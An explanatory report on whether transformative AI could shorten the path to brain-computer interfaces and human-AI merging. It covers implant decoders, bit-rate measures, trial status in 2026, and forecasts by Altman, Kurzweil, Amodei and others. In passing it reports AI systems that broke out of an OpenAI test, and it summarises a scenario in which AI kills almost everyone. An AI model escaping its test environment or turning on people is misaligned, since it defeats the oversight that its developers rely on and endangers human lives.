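# Could advanced AI speed up brain interfaces enough for humans to merge with AI?

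## What brain interfaces can do today and what merging would require

A brain-computer interface, or brain interface, is a device that reads signals from the brain into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or does both. Companies and universities build them mostly for people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor, type or speak through a computer. Some people in the AI industry also see them as a way for humans to merge with AI. Elon Musk started the implant company Neuralink in 2016 with the stated mission of getting ahead of superhuman AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects humans and machines to merge and thinks this is probably the best outcome available. Today's implants are a long way from making that possible. How quickly that could change depends on how much of the remaining work advanced AI could do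 and how much would take years anyway.

### From neuron to computer and back

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses, called spikes, that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode near a neuron picks up each spike as a tiny change in voltage. Intracortical electrodes, which sit inside the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), are close enough to record single neurons. Electrodes on the surface of the brain or on the scalp pick up the blended signals of large numbers of neurons. An amplifier then strengthens the signal, and a chip filters it and turns it into numbers.

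The next part of the chain is the decoder, the program that turns recorded brain signals into words, movements or commands. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017) describe a typical one in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*. They recorded from three people with paralysis through 96-channel silicon arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. An algorithm called a Kalman filter steered a cursor by keeping a running estimate of the movement the person intended and correcting it with each new batch of neural activity. For two of the three, a second algorithm detected attempted clicks from the pattern of neural activity that accompanies them.

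A decoder has to learn this from examples. Two of the participants first watched a cursor move on its own and tried to move along with it, which gave the software samples of neural activity paired with a known intention. The researchers then refitted the decoder on data recorded while the participants steered the cursor themselves. Using practice data to fit a decoder to one user's current signals is called calibration. After that, the user can see where the cursor goes and correct it. One participant, a woman with the motor neuron disease ALS, typed answers to questions this way at about 24 correct characters a minute.

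Neuralink's implant follows the same chain with different hardware. When Noland Arbaugh became its first recipient in January 2024, a surgeon removed a disc of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, according to Vance's LIFE magazine cover story, *The Merge*. The implant sends its signals wirelessly to a computer.

To write information into the brain, a computer selects a pattern of stimulation, a chip sends small pulses of current through the electrodes, and the neurons around each tip fire. When this happens in the visual cortex, the person sees a spot of light. Neuralink wants to use this in Blindsight, an implant for blind people, and has designed a stimulation chip with 1,680 channels for it, according to the trade newsletter Neurotech Reports. Musk expects the picture to be coarse at first.

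Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out, partly because it requires a better understanding of the neurons involved. A decoder can learn from enough examples without anyone knowing what each neuron does, and a user who sees the cursor drift can steer it back. For stimulation, someone has to find out which pattern of firing produces the intended perception.

Electrodes may not remain the best way to read from the brain or write to it. In November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made of living neurons, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). In this design, which so far exists only as a patent, technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would write to them.

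### Measuring how much an interface carries

Information rate, also called bandwidth, is how much information a person can convey through an interface each second, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one of eight equally likely targets conveys three bits.

For cursor control, laboratories measure the rate with a grid. In the version in *A Discriminative Approach to Bayesian Filtering with Applications to Human Neural Decoding* (2018), the screen holds 36 squares. The computer cues one at random, and the participant selects it by keeping the cursor inside it for a second. A run lasts three minutes, and the researchers lock the decoder's settings beforehand. The score, called the achieved bit rate, is

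$$R = \frac{S_c - S_i}{t}\,\log_2(N-1)$$

Here *S<sub>c</sub>* is the number of correct selections, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the number of incorrect ones, *t* is the length of the run in seconds, and *N* is the number of targets in the grid. Each incorrect selection cancels a correct one, because a typist who hits the wrong key must then press backspace to delete the error. A participant who makes more incorrect selections than correct ones scores zero. The formula uses *N* − 1 instead of *N* because one target is treated as the backspace key.

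Suppose a participant makes 95 correct and 5 incorrect selections in a three-minute run. That is a net 90 selections, or one every two seconds. Each net selection counts as log<sub>2</sub> 35, or about 5.13 bits, so the rate is 2.56 bits per second. Pandarinath and colleagues measured averages between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second for their three participants on a grid of this size.

The score depends on the test as well as the implant. If every selection requires a one-second hold, the maximum on a 36-square grid is 5.13 bits per second, however good the electrodes are. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, a study of a participant whose implant sits in the speech area, used grids of up to 14 by 14, where a correct selection is worth 7.6 bits. Neuralink scores its participants with a game, and its *Play Webgrid* offers the public a 35 by 35 grid. By the formula above,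 one net correct selection per second on that grid gives just over 10 bits per second. Neuralink's score also factors in the number of click types, so it may not match the laboratory measure exactly.

Studies of interfaces that read from outside the skull often use an older formula from Wolpaw and colleagues, which *Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs with a Novel BCI Wizard* applies to a speller with four flickering boxes. It gives the bits per selection as

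$$B = \log_2 N + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

where *P* is the share of selections that are correct. For the participant in the example it comes to 2.57 bits per second, practically the same answer. The two formulas part company when accuracy drops. If half the selections are wrong, the achieved bit rate is zero, while Wolpaw's formula still credits about 1.6 bits to every selection. Results from this line of work also tend to come in bits per minute, which makes them look sixty times larger to a careless reader.

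### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Neuralink had 21 people in its trials in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and counted more than 30 by November. Seven people are in its British trial, the host hospital reports (UCLH BRC, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). The worldwide total is higher because other companies also implant people. When Neuralink had seven users, Neurotech Reports put it far behind the older firm Blackrock Neurotech. Neuralink's participants have passed 10 bits per second with a cursor, about the score Neuralink (2024) reported for its own engineers using a mouse. In speech, one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with about one word in 17 wrong, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), an account of the company's announcement by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

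Of the leading brain implants designed to stay in place for years, only Neuracle's NEO has a regulator's approval for use outside trials. China cleared it in March 2026, and Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, calls it the world's first invasive brain interface to reach clinical use. The long-term implants that American companies are developing for people with paralysis are all still investigational, so doctors may implant them only in a study. They are moving from feasibility studies, which test and refine a device in a few people, towards pivotal trials, which must produce the evidence for an application to sell it.

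The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given Neuralink permission to start a pivotal trial called LINK, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, but Neuralink has not announced how many people it will enrol or how long the trial will run. Synchron, whose implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, was preparing a pivotal trial in June, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, is at an earlier stage. It began human trials of its Connexus implant this year and announced in October that it could recruit for its feasibility study from anywhere in the United States.

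### Three things people call merging

The word covers at least three different arrangements, and they need very different technology.

The most modest form of merging is faster control of a computer. Musk often says that anyone with a phone is already a kind of cyborg, limited by how slowly thumbs can type. In his 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he guessed that implants might carry a megabit per second within about five years, some 100,000 times the 10 bits per second that Neuralink's users manage now. The current rate is a great gain for a person with paralysis, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to do what they can already do with a mouse.

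Today's brain interfaces are not clearly faster than hands and voice at conveying information, and implanting them is still too risky for elective surgery. Paradromics estimates that speech carries about 40 bits per second. Musk says he would offer implants to healthy people only after thousands of patients have used them for years with minimal risk.

The electrodes may not be the tightest limit. Paradromics (2026) reports about 202 and 230 bits per second from implants in two sheep. But that benchmark uses the brain's responses to stimuli presented by researchers, so it measures how much information the implant can pick up, not how much a person could deliberately send.

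A two-way exchange with an AI requires more, because the system would have to read what someone wants to say or ask and put the answer directly into the brain. Current implants do at most the first of these. In September 2026 Paradromics reported that its first participant had talked with her grandchildren on the phone through her implant. The implant used signals from her neurons to produce her side of the call, but she still had to hear their replies in the ordinary way. Someone who uses an implant to type to a chatbot also has to read or hear its answers, so Vance's description of Arbaugh as someone who would have AI "fused right into his brain" goes well beyond what the device does, which is record movement signals and move a cursor.

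A real exchange with an AI would need decoders for more than attempted movement and speech. It would also need stimulation that conveys meaning, such as a sentence or a diagram, whereas Blindsight aims to produce rough images. And it would have to work better than a screen, because people already take in an AI's answers quite well through their eyes and ears.

Merging in the full sense means linking a brain and an AI so closely that they think and act as one system. Musk pictures the AI as a third layer on top of the two he sees in the brain, the limbic system, which produces desires, and the cortex, which plans how to satisfy them. Such an AI would help a person remember, weigh options and plan before they had put anything into words. This would have several requirements, and no implant in human trials comes close to meeting any of them. The implant would have to record from many brain regions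 at once, far beyond the patches of motor cortex that today's devices cover. Scientists would have to know how neurons represent a memory or a half-formed plan, well enough to write one into the brain. The AI's contribution would have to arrive fast enough to keep up with the person's thinking, and the hardware would have to last for decades.

Altman also uses "merge" more loosely. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argues that the process has already begun with phones and social media feeds, and that becoming close friends with a chatbot could count as a form of it. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a critic objects that people who form intimate relationships with an AI have not merged with it. That seems right, and such a friendship doesn't require a brain interface.

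### Merging as protection against AI

Musk argues that people put out information so slowly that an advanced AI would have only a weak link to what humanity wants, and that a faster connection would help keep the two aligned. Altman argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it is better for humans and AI to be one team. Both hope to remove the separation between people and AI, or as Musk put it in a tweet reported by Fortune (2017), "to avoid AI becoming other."

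Musk has hedged this from the start. In Dubai in 2017 he said that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem", the problem of keeping control of an AI more capable than its makers (ITPro, *Elon Musk*). In 2024 he called it an idea that may help with AI safety but declined to call it a sure thing. He also has an argument that has little to do with safety. In a Neuralink presentation quoted by Verdict, he said that even a harmless AI would leave people behind, and that a good enough interface would let them "go along for the ride".

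The safety argument also depends on timing. In an earlier interview reported by Inverse, Musk told Fridman that the link between brain and machine has to arrive before digital superintelligence or not long after it. If he is right, the speed of development matters as much as whether merging is possible at all.

### The work that remains

Getting from the implants of 2026 to merging in the full sense involves seven kinds of work:

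- **Decoding:** turning recorded signals into words and movements, and eventually into other kinds of thought.
- **Data:** collecting enough brain recordings to train the decoders.
- **Sensing:** reading useful signals without opening the skull, if physics allows it.
- **Materials:** making electrodes that go on working for years inside living tissue.
- **Surgery:** placing implants safely in far more people than neurosurgeons can treat now.
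- **Neuroscience:** finding out what patterns of activity mean, and how to write them in.
- **Trials:** showing in people, over time, that a device is safe and does what its maker promises.

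## The case that brain interfaces would follow soon after transformative AI

All seven kinds of work are slow when people do them. The case for merging soon assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most research and engineering work at or above expert level, would finish them in a few years. Sam Altman and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expect people to merge with AI in this way. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a broader forecast of a century of progress in biology and neuroscience within a decade. If his reasoning holds, much of it should apply to brain interfaces too.

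### Altman and OpenAI

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman speculates about what people might discover by 2035. In one of his examples, a major materials science breakthrough may be followed by "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next year". He thinks some people will then probably decide to "plug in", though he expects the merge as a whole to happen slowly.

He expects such speed because AI accelerates research, including research on AI itself. If AI lets people do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, he argues, progress will look very different. Robots that build more robots could do something similar for factories. He doesn't describe the materials breakthrough or what would have to happen in the year after it. A year might be long enough to build a prototype around a new material, but not to learn whether an implant still works after five years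 in someone's head. The forecast is easier to believe if it refers to the first working devices rather than a product that healthy people could buy.

In January 2026, OpenAI invested in the seed round of Merge Labs, a new brain interface company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity with several researchers and entrepreneurs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes two ways AI would help. It would speed up research in bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering, and it would help run the finished interface by interpreting what the user intends, adapting to that person and coping with "limited and noisy signals". The second use doesn't require transformative AI, since decoders already do a simple version of it. OpenAI gives no date for any of this, and its chief executive co-founded Merge Labs, so the announcement is better evidence of OpenAI's aims than of how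 long the work will take.

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman had said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". An analyst quoted in the article disagreed, because the AI systems that had just broken out of an OpenAI test were still pursuing a task people had set them.

### Kurzweil's dates

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans to merge with computers around 2045. He keeps the 2045 date in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and writes that with the aid of superhuman AI, "we will engineer brain–computer interfaces that vastly expand our neocortices" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review). The additional neurons would be virtual and run in the cloud. He told Science Friday that human-level AI might well come before 2029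 but that he was sticking with 2045.

That leaves about sixteen years between human-level AI and merging, a long time by the AI industry's standards. But Kurzweil expects a first connection sooner. In a TED talk quoted by NAB Amplify, he predicted that nanobots would link brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

Work on anything of that kind has barely begun. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would travel to the brain. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company is still experimenting on mice, and that the cap it showed visitors was a non-working mock-up.

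### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed argument that science would advance quickly after transformative AI. He defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do remotely through a computer. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and although it has no body, it can direct laboratory equipment, robots and people. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a demanding definition of transformative AI, and Amodei counts his forecasts from the day such a system exists.

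He then asks how much all this intelligence would help. In economics, the marginal returns to labour or capital are how much more a business produces when it adds a little more of that input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to think about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, and he lists five other factors that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. The last column of the table applies them to brain interfaces, which he doesn't do.

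| Limiting factor | Amodei's explanation | A case from brain interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another | Finding out whether an electrode lasts for years in living tissue |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Recordings from inside human brains, which few people can provide |
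| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are | Working out which pattern of firing stands for an idea |
| Constraints from humans | Laws govern clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits | Approval of implants, and healthy people's reluctance to have brain surgery |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and chips can hold only so many transistors | The blurring of signals on their way from the neurons to the scalp |

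Amodei gives particle physics as an example of a field that may be limited more by data than by intelligence. Altman imagines AI solving particle physics in one year, in the same sentence as his forecast for brain interfaces. They seem to have quite different ideas of what holds science back.

Amodei doesn't think the five factors are fixed, apart from physical laws. AI might develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments, build instruments that collect the missing data, or help reform clinical trials. He expects these factors to limit AI at first, but he thinks it will find more and more ways around them.

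Amodei's central claim is that most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major advance a year. These are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. Amodei thinks powerful AI could produce such advances at least ten times as fast. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing.

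At ten times the rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the compressed 21st century. He is very sceptical that AI could do the same in one year, because experiments take time, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers need a certain number of attempts to learn what nobody can work out by logic.

He expects clinical trials to delay progress less than people think. He says many are slow because the drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. This argument is less reassuring for brain implants. A trial could show within weeks that a very good implant lets someone type faster, but it would still have to run for years to show that the implant stays safe and keeps working that long.

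Amodei once built probes for recording from small groups of neurons, and he applies the same tenfold speed-up to neuroscience. He sees four routes to progress:

- Molecular biology, chemistry and genetics, including new drugs.
- Finer tools for measuring and changing what individual neurons do.
- Computational neuroscience that borrows from AI. Researchers studying artificial networks have already found a mechanism that others later rediscovered in the brains of mice.
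- Behavioural treatments, such as an AI coach.

The finer tools matter most for brain interfaces, and in a footnote Amodei also suggests that advances in materials and miniaturisation could lead to better implants. But his neuroscience section is about curing mental illness and improving how people feel and think, and it doesn't mention merging with AI. He does discuss mind uploading, which means copying a brain's patterns into software, and thinks it would probably take longer than 5 to 10 years even with powerful AI. Merging in the full sense would go further than a better implant but wouldn't require copying the whole brain. It would probably require much more knowledge of how neurons represent thoughts than treating depression would.

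Amodei's argument also doesn't translate directly into a forecast for any single technology. He thinks most of the big discoveries are independent, so AI could pursue many of them at once. That would increase the number of discoveries per year without shortening the time each one takes once work on it begins. If merging requires a long chain of advances, each depending on the one before, AI will speed it up less than biology as a whole.

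Amodei has repeated the forecast several times since. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In September he said that AI could help cure most diseases in 5 to 10 years, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he gave cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that his 2024 timeline was conditional on powerful AI arriving. The two fit together only if he thinks it is nearly here. Drug company executives and medical experts responded that AI can't bypass trials and approvals, as Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer,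 Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

### What forecasters expect after an AI research boom

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a conclusion much like Amodei's through a different argument, based on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. If AI and human effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times as large by the end. They argue that this growth would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

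They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, because researchers can do so much of the work by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Brain interfaces involve both kinds of work, since decoders are software but electrodes have to spend time in living tissue before anyone knows how good they are.

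AI 2027, a detailed scenario by a group of AI forecasters, gives more specific dates. In its "racing" ending, AI becomes much better than the best human at every cognitive task in December 2027. New medicines arrive weekly by mid-2028, though they still move through the FDA at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, and most diseases have cures by the end of 2029. People still talk to the AI through screens and augmented reality glasses, and nobody gets a brain interface before the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. This omission is only weak evidence against brain interfaces arriving soon after transformative AI, because the story is about who controls AI, and the forecasters have since changed their minds on some points, as the interviewer notes in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

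Bashkansky (2026), who builds the technology, gives a much bolder timetable in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. In this scenario, a headband in 2027 turns vague thoughts into instructions for an AI. By 2030 Conduit, the startup behind the headband, has begun work on implants and on writing information into the brain, and by 2035 the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb". Bashkansky calls the scenario optimistic but highly plausible. It depends mainly on collecting far more brain data, and much less on AI that does the science.

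### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument for brain interfaces step by step. Put together from their reasons, it goes like this:

1. Transformative AI will arrive within a few years. This is a question about AI, and none of the work on brain interfaces can settle it.
2. It will make the discoveries that brain interfaces need about ten times as fast as people would. Decoding, materials and neuroscience test this premise, because each still needs new ideas that AI might supply.
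3. The necessary signals and data are within reach. The work on data and sensing tests this, since no amount of intelligence can recover information that a sensor never picked up.
4. The waiting that AI can't remove will add up to only a few years. Materials come in again here, because a new electrode has to prove that it lasts. Surgery and trials test the premise too.
5. The resulting interface will be good enough for merging. This depends mostly on neuroscience, and partly on decoding.

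If all five premises are true, people could merge with AI within about ten years of transformative AI. Altman's example needs a stronger form of the fourth premise, in which only a year passes between the new material and the interface. The fifth is much easier to satisfy if merging only means controlling a computer faster than with a mouse.

### Today's tools, automated research and superintelligence

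How much faster the work goes also depends on which AI the forecaster has in mind. A simple formula helps to show why. Let *L* be the years of a project that go into thinking, designing and analysing, and *W* the years spent waiting for experiments and trials. If AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the project takes

$$T = W + \frac{L}{s}$$

Suppose a project would take people alone twenty years, with ten spent on work that AI speeds up and ten on work that it doesn't. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were reporting they had become two or three times as productive with AI. If AI makes the first kind of work 2.5 times as fast, the project takes fourteen years. That saves six years using only the kind of AI tools that scientists already have, but it is still far slower than doing a decade of research in a year.

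AI that automates research might raise *s* to ten, which would cut the project to eleven years. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking, could raise *s* without limit, but the project would still take ten years unless the AI also shortened the waiting. It might do that by getting designs right in fewer attempts, or by predicting what happens in a human body well enough to replace some of the animal experiments. A forecast that relies on superintelligence therefore depends on how much of the waiting the AI could remove.

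Relying on superintelligence to design the interface also makes the timing worse for anyone who wants to merge with AI as protection. Musk said the link between brain and machine has to arrive before superintelligence or not long after it, and an interface that only superintelligence can design can't arrive before it.

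## How far better AI can improve decoding from implants

Decoders are software, so they should gain more from better AI than any other part of a brain interface. Speech decoders are useful for measuring that gain because researchers can score them word by word and several teams have worked on the same recordings. Nearly all the evidence so far is about AI used inside the decoder, rather than AI that does the research to improve it.

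### From spikes to a spoken sentence

Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, has the longest record of using a speech decoder at home. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* tells his story, and *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the decoder works. In 2023, surgeons at the University of California, Davis, put four arrays of 64 electrodes each into the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When Harrell tries to talk, neurons there still produce commands for his lips and tongue, but his muscles can't carry them out well enough for most people to understand him.

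The computers first reduce every 20 milliseconds of voltage from each electrode to two numbers. One is how many times the voltage crosses a threshold, which usually means that a nearby neuron has fired. The other is the signal's power in the frequency range where this firing shows up. 256 electrodes therefore yield 512 numbers 50 times a second.

A neural network turns these numbers into phonemes, the units of sound that make up words, such as the three in "cat". Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability for each of the 39 phonemes of American English, for silence, and for a blank that means no new phoneme has started. The training method needs only the sentence, not the times when Harrell tried to make each sound, because it accounts for all the ways the sentence's phonemes could be spread over the recording.

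Next, while Harrell is talking, a simple model of which words tend to follow one another produces a list of likely sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When he finishes, a large language model scores the sentences again, taking his last few sentences into account. The highest-scoring sentence appears on the screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read it aloud.

The first guess at each word appears on the screen about a fifth of a second after the neural activity. The final version of a sentence takes about another 1.8 seconds, almost all of it due to the language model. Paradromics (2026) is working with the chipmaker NVIDIA to reduce the computing delay to below 100 milliseconds for this kind of decoder, and below 10 milliseconds for one that converts neural activity directly to sound.

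### What each part contributes

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) defines it as

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words, and *N* the number of words in the sentence the person was trying to say. The phoneme error rate works the same way with phonemes.

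Results from a public competition show how much language models add to accuracy. Researchers at Stanford released recordings from a participant with ALS who had 128 implanted electrodes, and withheld the text of 1,200 sentences for scoring. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (Willett, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the best teams' methods. The winners' neural network got about 15% of phonemes wrong. If those errors fell at random, about half of all four-phoneme words would contain at least one. But after language models chose the most likely sentences, only about 8% of words were wrong.

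The winners lowered their network's phoneme error rate from 16.62% to 15.34% by training it on the transitions between phonemes. They gained more by training ten separate decoders and having GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, merge the ten versions of each sentence, which lowered the word error rate from 8.09% to 5.77%. The third-placed team also merged sentences with a language model. It found that text invented by the model was one of the biggest sources of error until the team changed the prompt and trained the model for the task.

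A year later, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, replaced the network with one they had first trained on recordings from other people and from monkeys. Their best system cut the word error rate from the standard decoder's 9.76% to 5.10% on the Stanford recordings, and from 6.67% to 1.76% on Harrell's. Both systems decoded the same recordings, so all of the improvement came from software. But this version can't run live because the network processes the whole sentence before decoding any of it, and the researchers expect a live version to be somewhat less accurate.

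They also tried a design in which a large language model reads the neural activity directly. It made about half as many errors as the previous attempt of this kind but still did worse than the conventional chain. Smaller language models generally did better than larger ones, because there were few sentences to train on and the task is closer to translation than to reasoning. Putting a much more intelligent model inside a decoder therefore won't necessarily make the decoder more accurate. But an AI that can do research might invent a better design, as the competitors did.

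### Nineteen months at home, and one week

The table shows how quickly speech decoders have improved. The first four rows come from a review, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), and the last comes from IT之家. Each row covers one participant, and both UC Davis rows cover Harrell.

| Team | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Inside the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
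| UC San Francisco, 2023 | On the surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| UC Davis, 2024 | Inside the cortex | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| UC Davis, 2026 | Inside the cortex | 125,000 | 56 in home use | 0.8% when copying sentences |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Inside the cortex | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

Harrell used his decoder at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, including time when it was on but idle. His carers connected it each morning, and no researcher had to be there. He produced 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. Before the implant, he could type about six words a minute with a mouse he moved with his head.

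The decoder was less accurate in conversation than in tests. Harrell rated 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct straight away. He corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged almost 11 words, so if only 0.8% of words had been wrong, with the errors scattered at random, about 92% of sentences would have been right the first time. Part of the gap arose because the most accurate decoder was available only in the last few months. Harrell's tiredness, his speed and the topic also affected accuracy. Better AI could probably still improve decoding quite a lot in conversation, but there is little left to improve when he copies sentences from a screen.

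His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute mainly because he changed how he tried to speak, not because the software improved. He stopped trying to produce sound and mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring. In tests, silent mouthing raised his speed but lowered the decoder's accuracy from over 99% to 96.5%. A better decoder could recover the lost accuracy, but it can't make someone attempt words faster than they are able to.

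Neuralink announced its result on 28 October 2026 and presented it at a meeting of ALS researchers. For a first week of use, 75 words a minute is remarkably fast. Harrell's decoder was 90.2% accurate on its second day, according to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, but he was speaking much more slowly. Neuralink hasn't published a full paper, however, and it isn't clear whether 75 was the average speed or the highest, or whether the participant was reading prepared sentences, as 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. The study will enrol about six people, mainly to count harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months.

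### Missing information and imperfect models

In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, Matt Angle, the founder and head of Paradromics, distinguishes between model-limited and information-limited systems. A system is model-limited if the sensor has recorded enough information for the task but the program can't make full use of it. It is information-limited if the sensor hasn't recorded enough, so even a perfectly trained program would fail. One sign of a model-limited system is that another program does better with the same recording.

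Angle compares this to reading a road sign in a blurred photograph. An AI can guess that a red octagon has "stop" written on it. If the sign displays live traffic news, the AI can produce a plausible message, but it can't determine what the sign showed that day.

In information theory this is the data processing inequality. Let *X* be what a person is trying to say, *Y* what the electrodes record, and *Z* the decoder's output. If the decoder's only access to *X* is through *Y*, then

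$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In words, the output can't tell us more about what the person meant than the recording does. A decoder may lose information on the way, and a better decoder loses less, but no decoder can create any.

Language models don't break this rule. They contain knowledge of what people tend to say, so the electrodes have to supply fewer bits to single out the right sentence. A camera or a transcript of the conversation so far can add information about what the person wants, but that information doesn't come from the person's brain.

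Angle concludes that today's brain interfaces are information-limited. His company, Paradromics, develops high-density implants, so he has a commercial reason to think electrodes matter more than software. By his own test, the claim is too strong for implants like Harrell's, because Zhang and colleagues removed almost three-quarters of the errors without new electrodes.

The claim is more convincing for electrodes that sit further from the neurons. Angle compares intracortical electrodes to microphones in the stands of a football stadium, and surface electrodes to microphones in the car park. Extra microphones in the stands pick up new conversations, while extra ones in the car park mostly record the same roar. He estimates that implants inside blood vessels, such as the one made by his competitor Synchron, achieve less than one bit per second, or three to four words a minute.

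He also cites the UC San Francisco team's 25% error rate as a sign of how little surface electrodes pick up. But that result dates from 2023, when Stanford's decoder had a similar error rate with electrodes inside the cortex, though Stanford's vocabulary was far larger. These figures don't show how well a 2026 decoder would do with the San Francisco recordings.

### What 200 bits per second in sheep means

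In the Paradromics benchmark, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues played rapid tones to two sheep with implants in the auditory cortex, where different neurons respond to different pitches (*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*). A small neural network worked out each tone from the activity on 421 channels between 10 and 60 milliseconds after the tone began. The information transfer rate averaged about 202 bits per second in one sheep and 230 in the other over several sessions, nine to ten months after surgery.

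The rate was highest with tones that lasted about 10 milliseconds. At a hundred tones a second, 200 bits per second is about two bits per tone, enough to tell four equally likely tones apart. The rate also rose as the team included more channels, so the number of electrodes limited the result for this task.

This is good evidence that the implant can record far more than the roughly 40 bits per second that Angle gives for speech, and that it still works after most of a year. But the sheep only had to hear the tones, and the researchers chose sounds that auditory neurons can follow very quickly. Someone using a speech decoder has to think of the words and attempt to say them. Even a perfect speech decoder could convey only what the person was trying to say, so better decoding could bring people with paralysis up to the speed of ordinary speech but no faster. To exceed that speed, an interface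 would have to read something other than attempted speech.

### When AI fills in the rest

When a signal is weak, AI can complete the user's message or action by guessing. Harrell's decoder already does some of this. In answers published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), he points out that sentences of three words or fewer often go wrong, because the decoder works much better with more context. He can see and correct the text, but he estimates that he fully fixes a faulty sentence only 30 to 40% of the time.

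A language model that repairs a garbled sentence may also change its meaning. 江流川 gives the example of a patient who wants to report chest pain or refuse a treatment. An average error rate doesn't show how often a decoder gets messages like these wrong.

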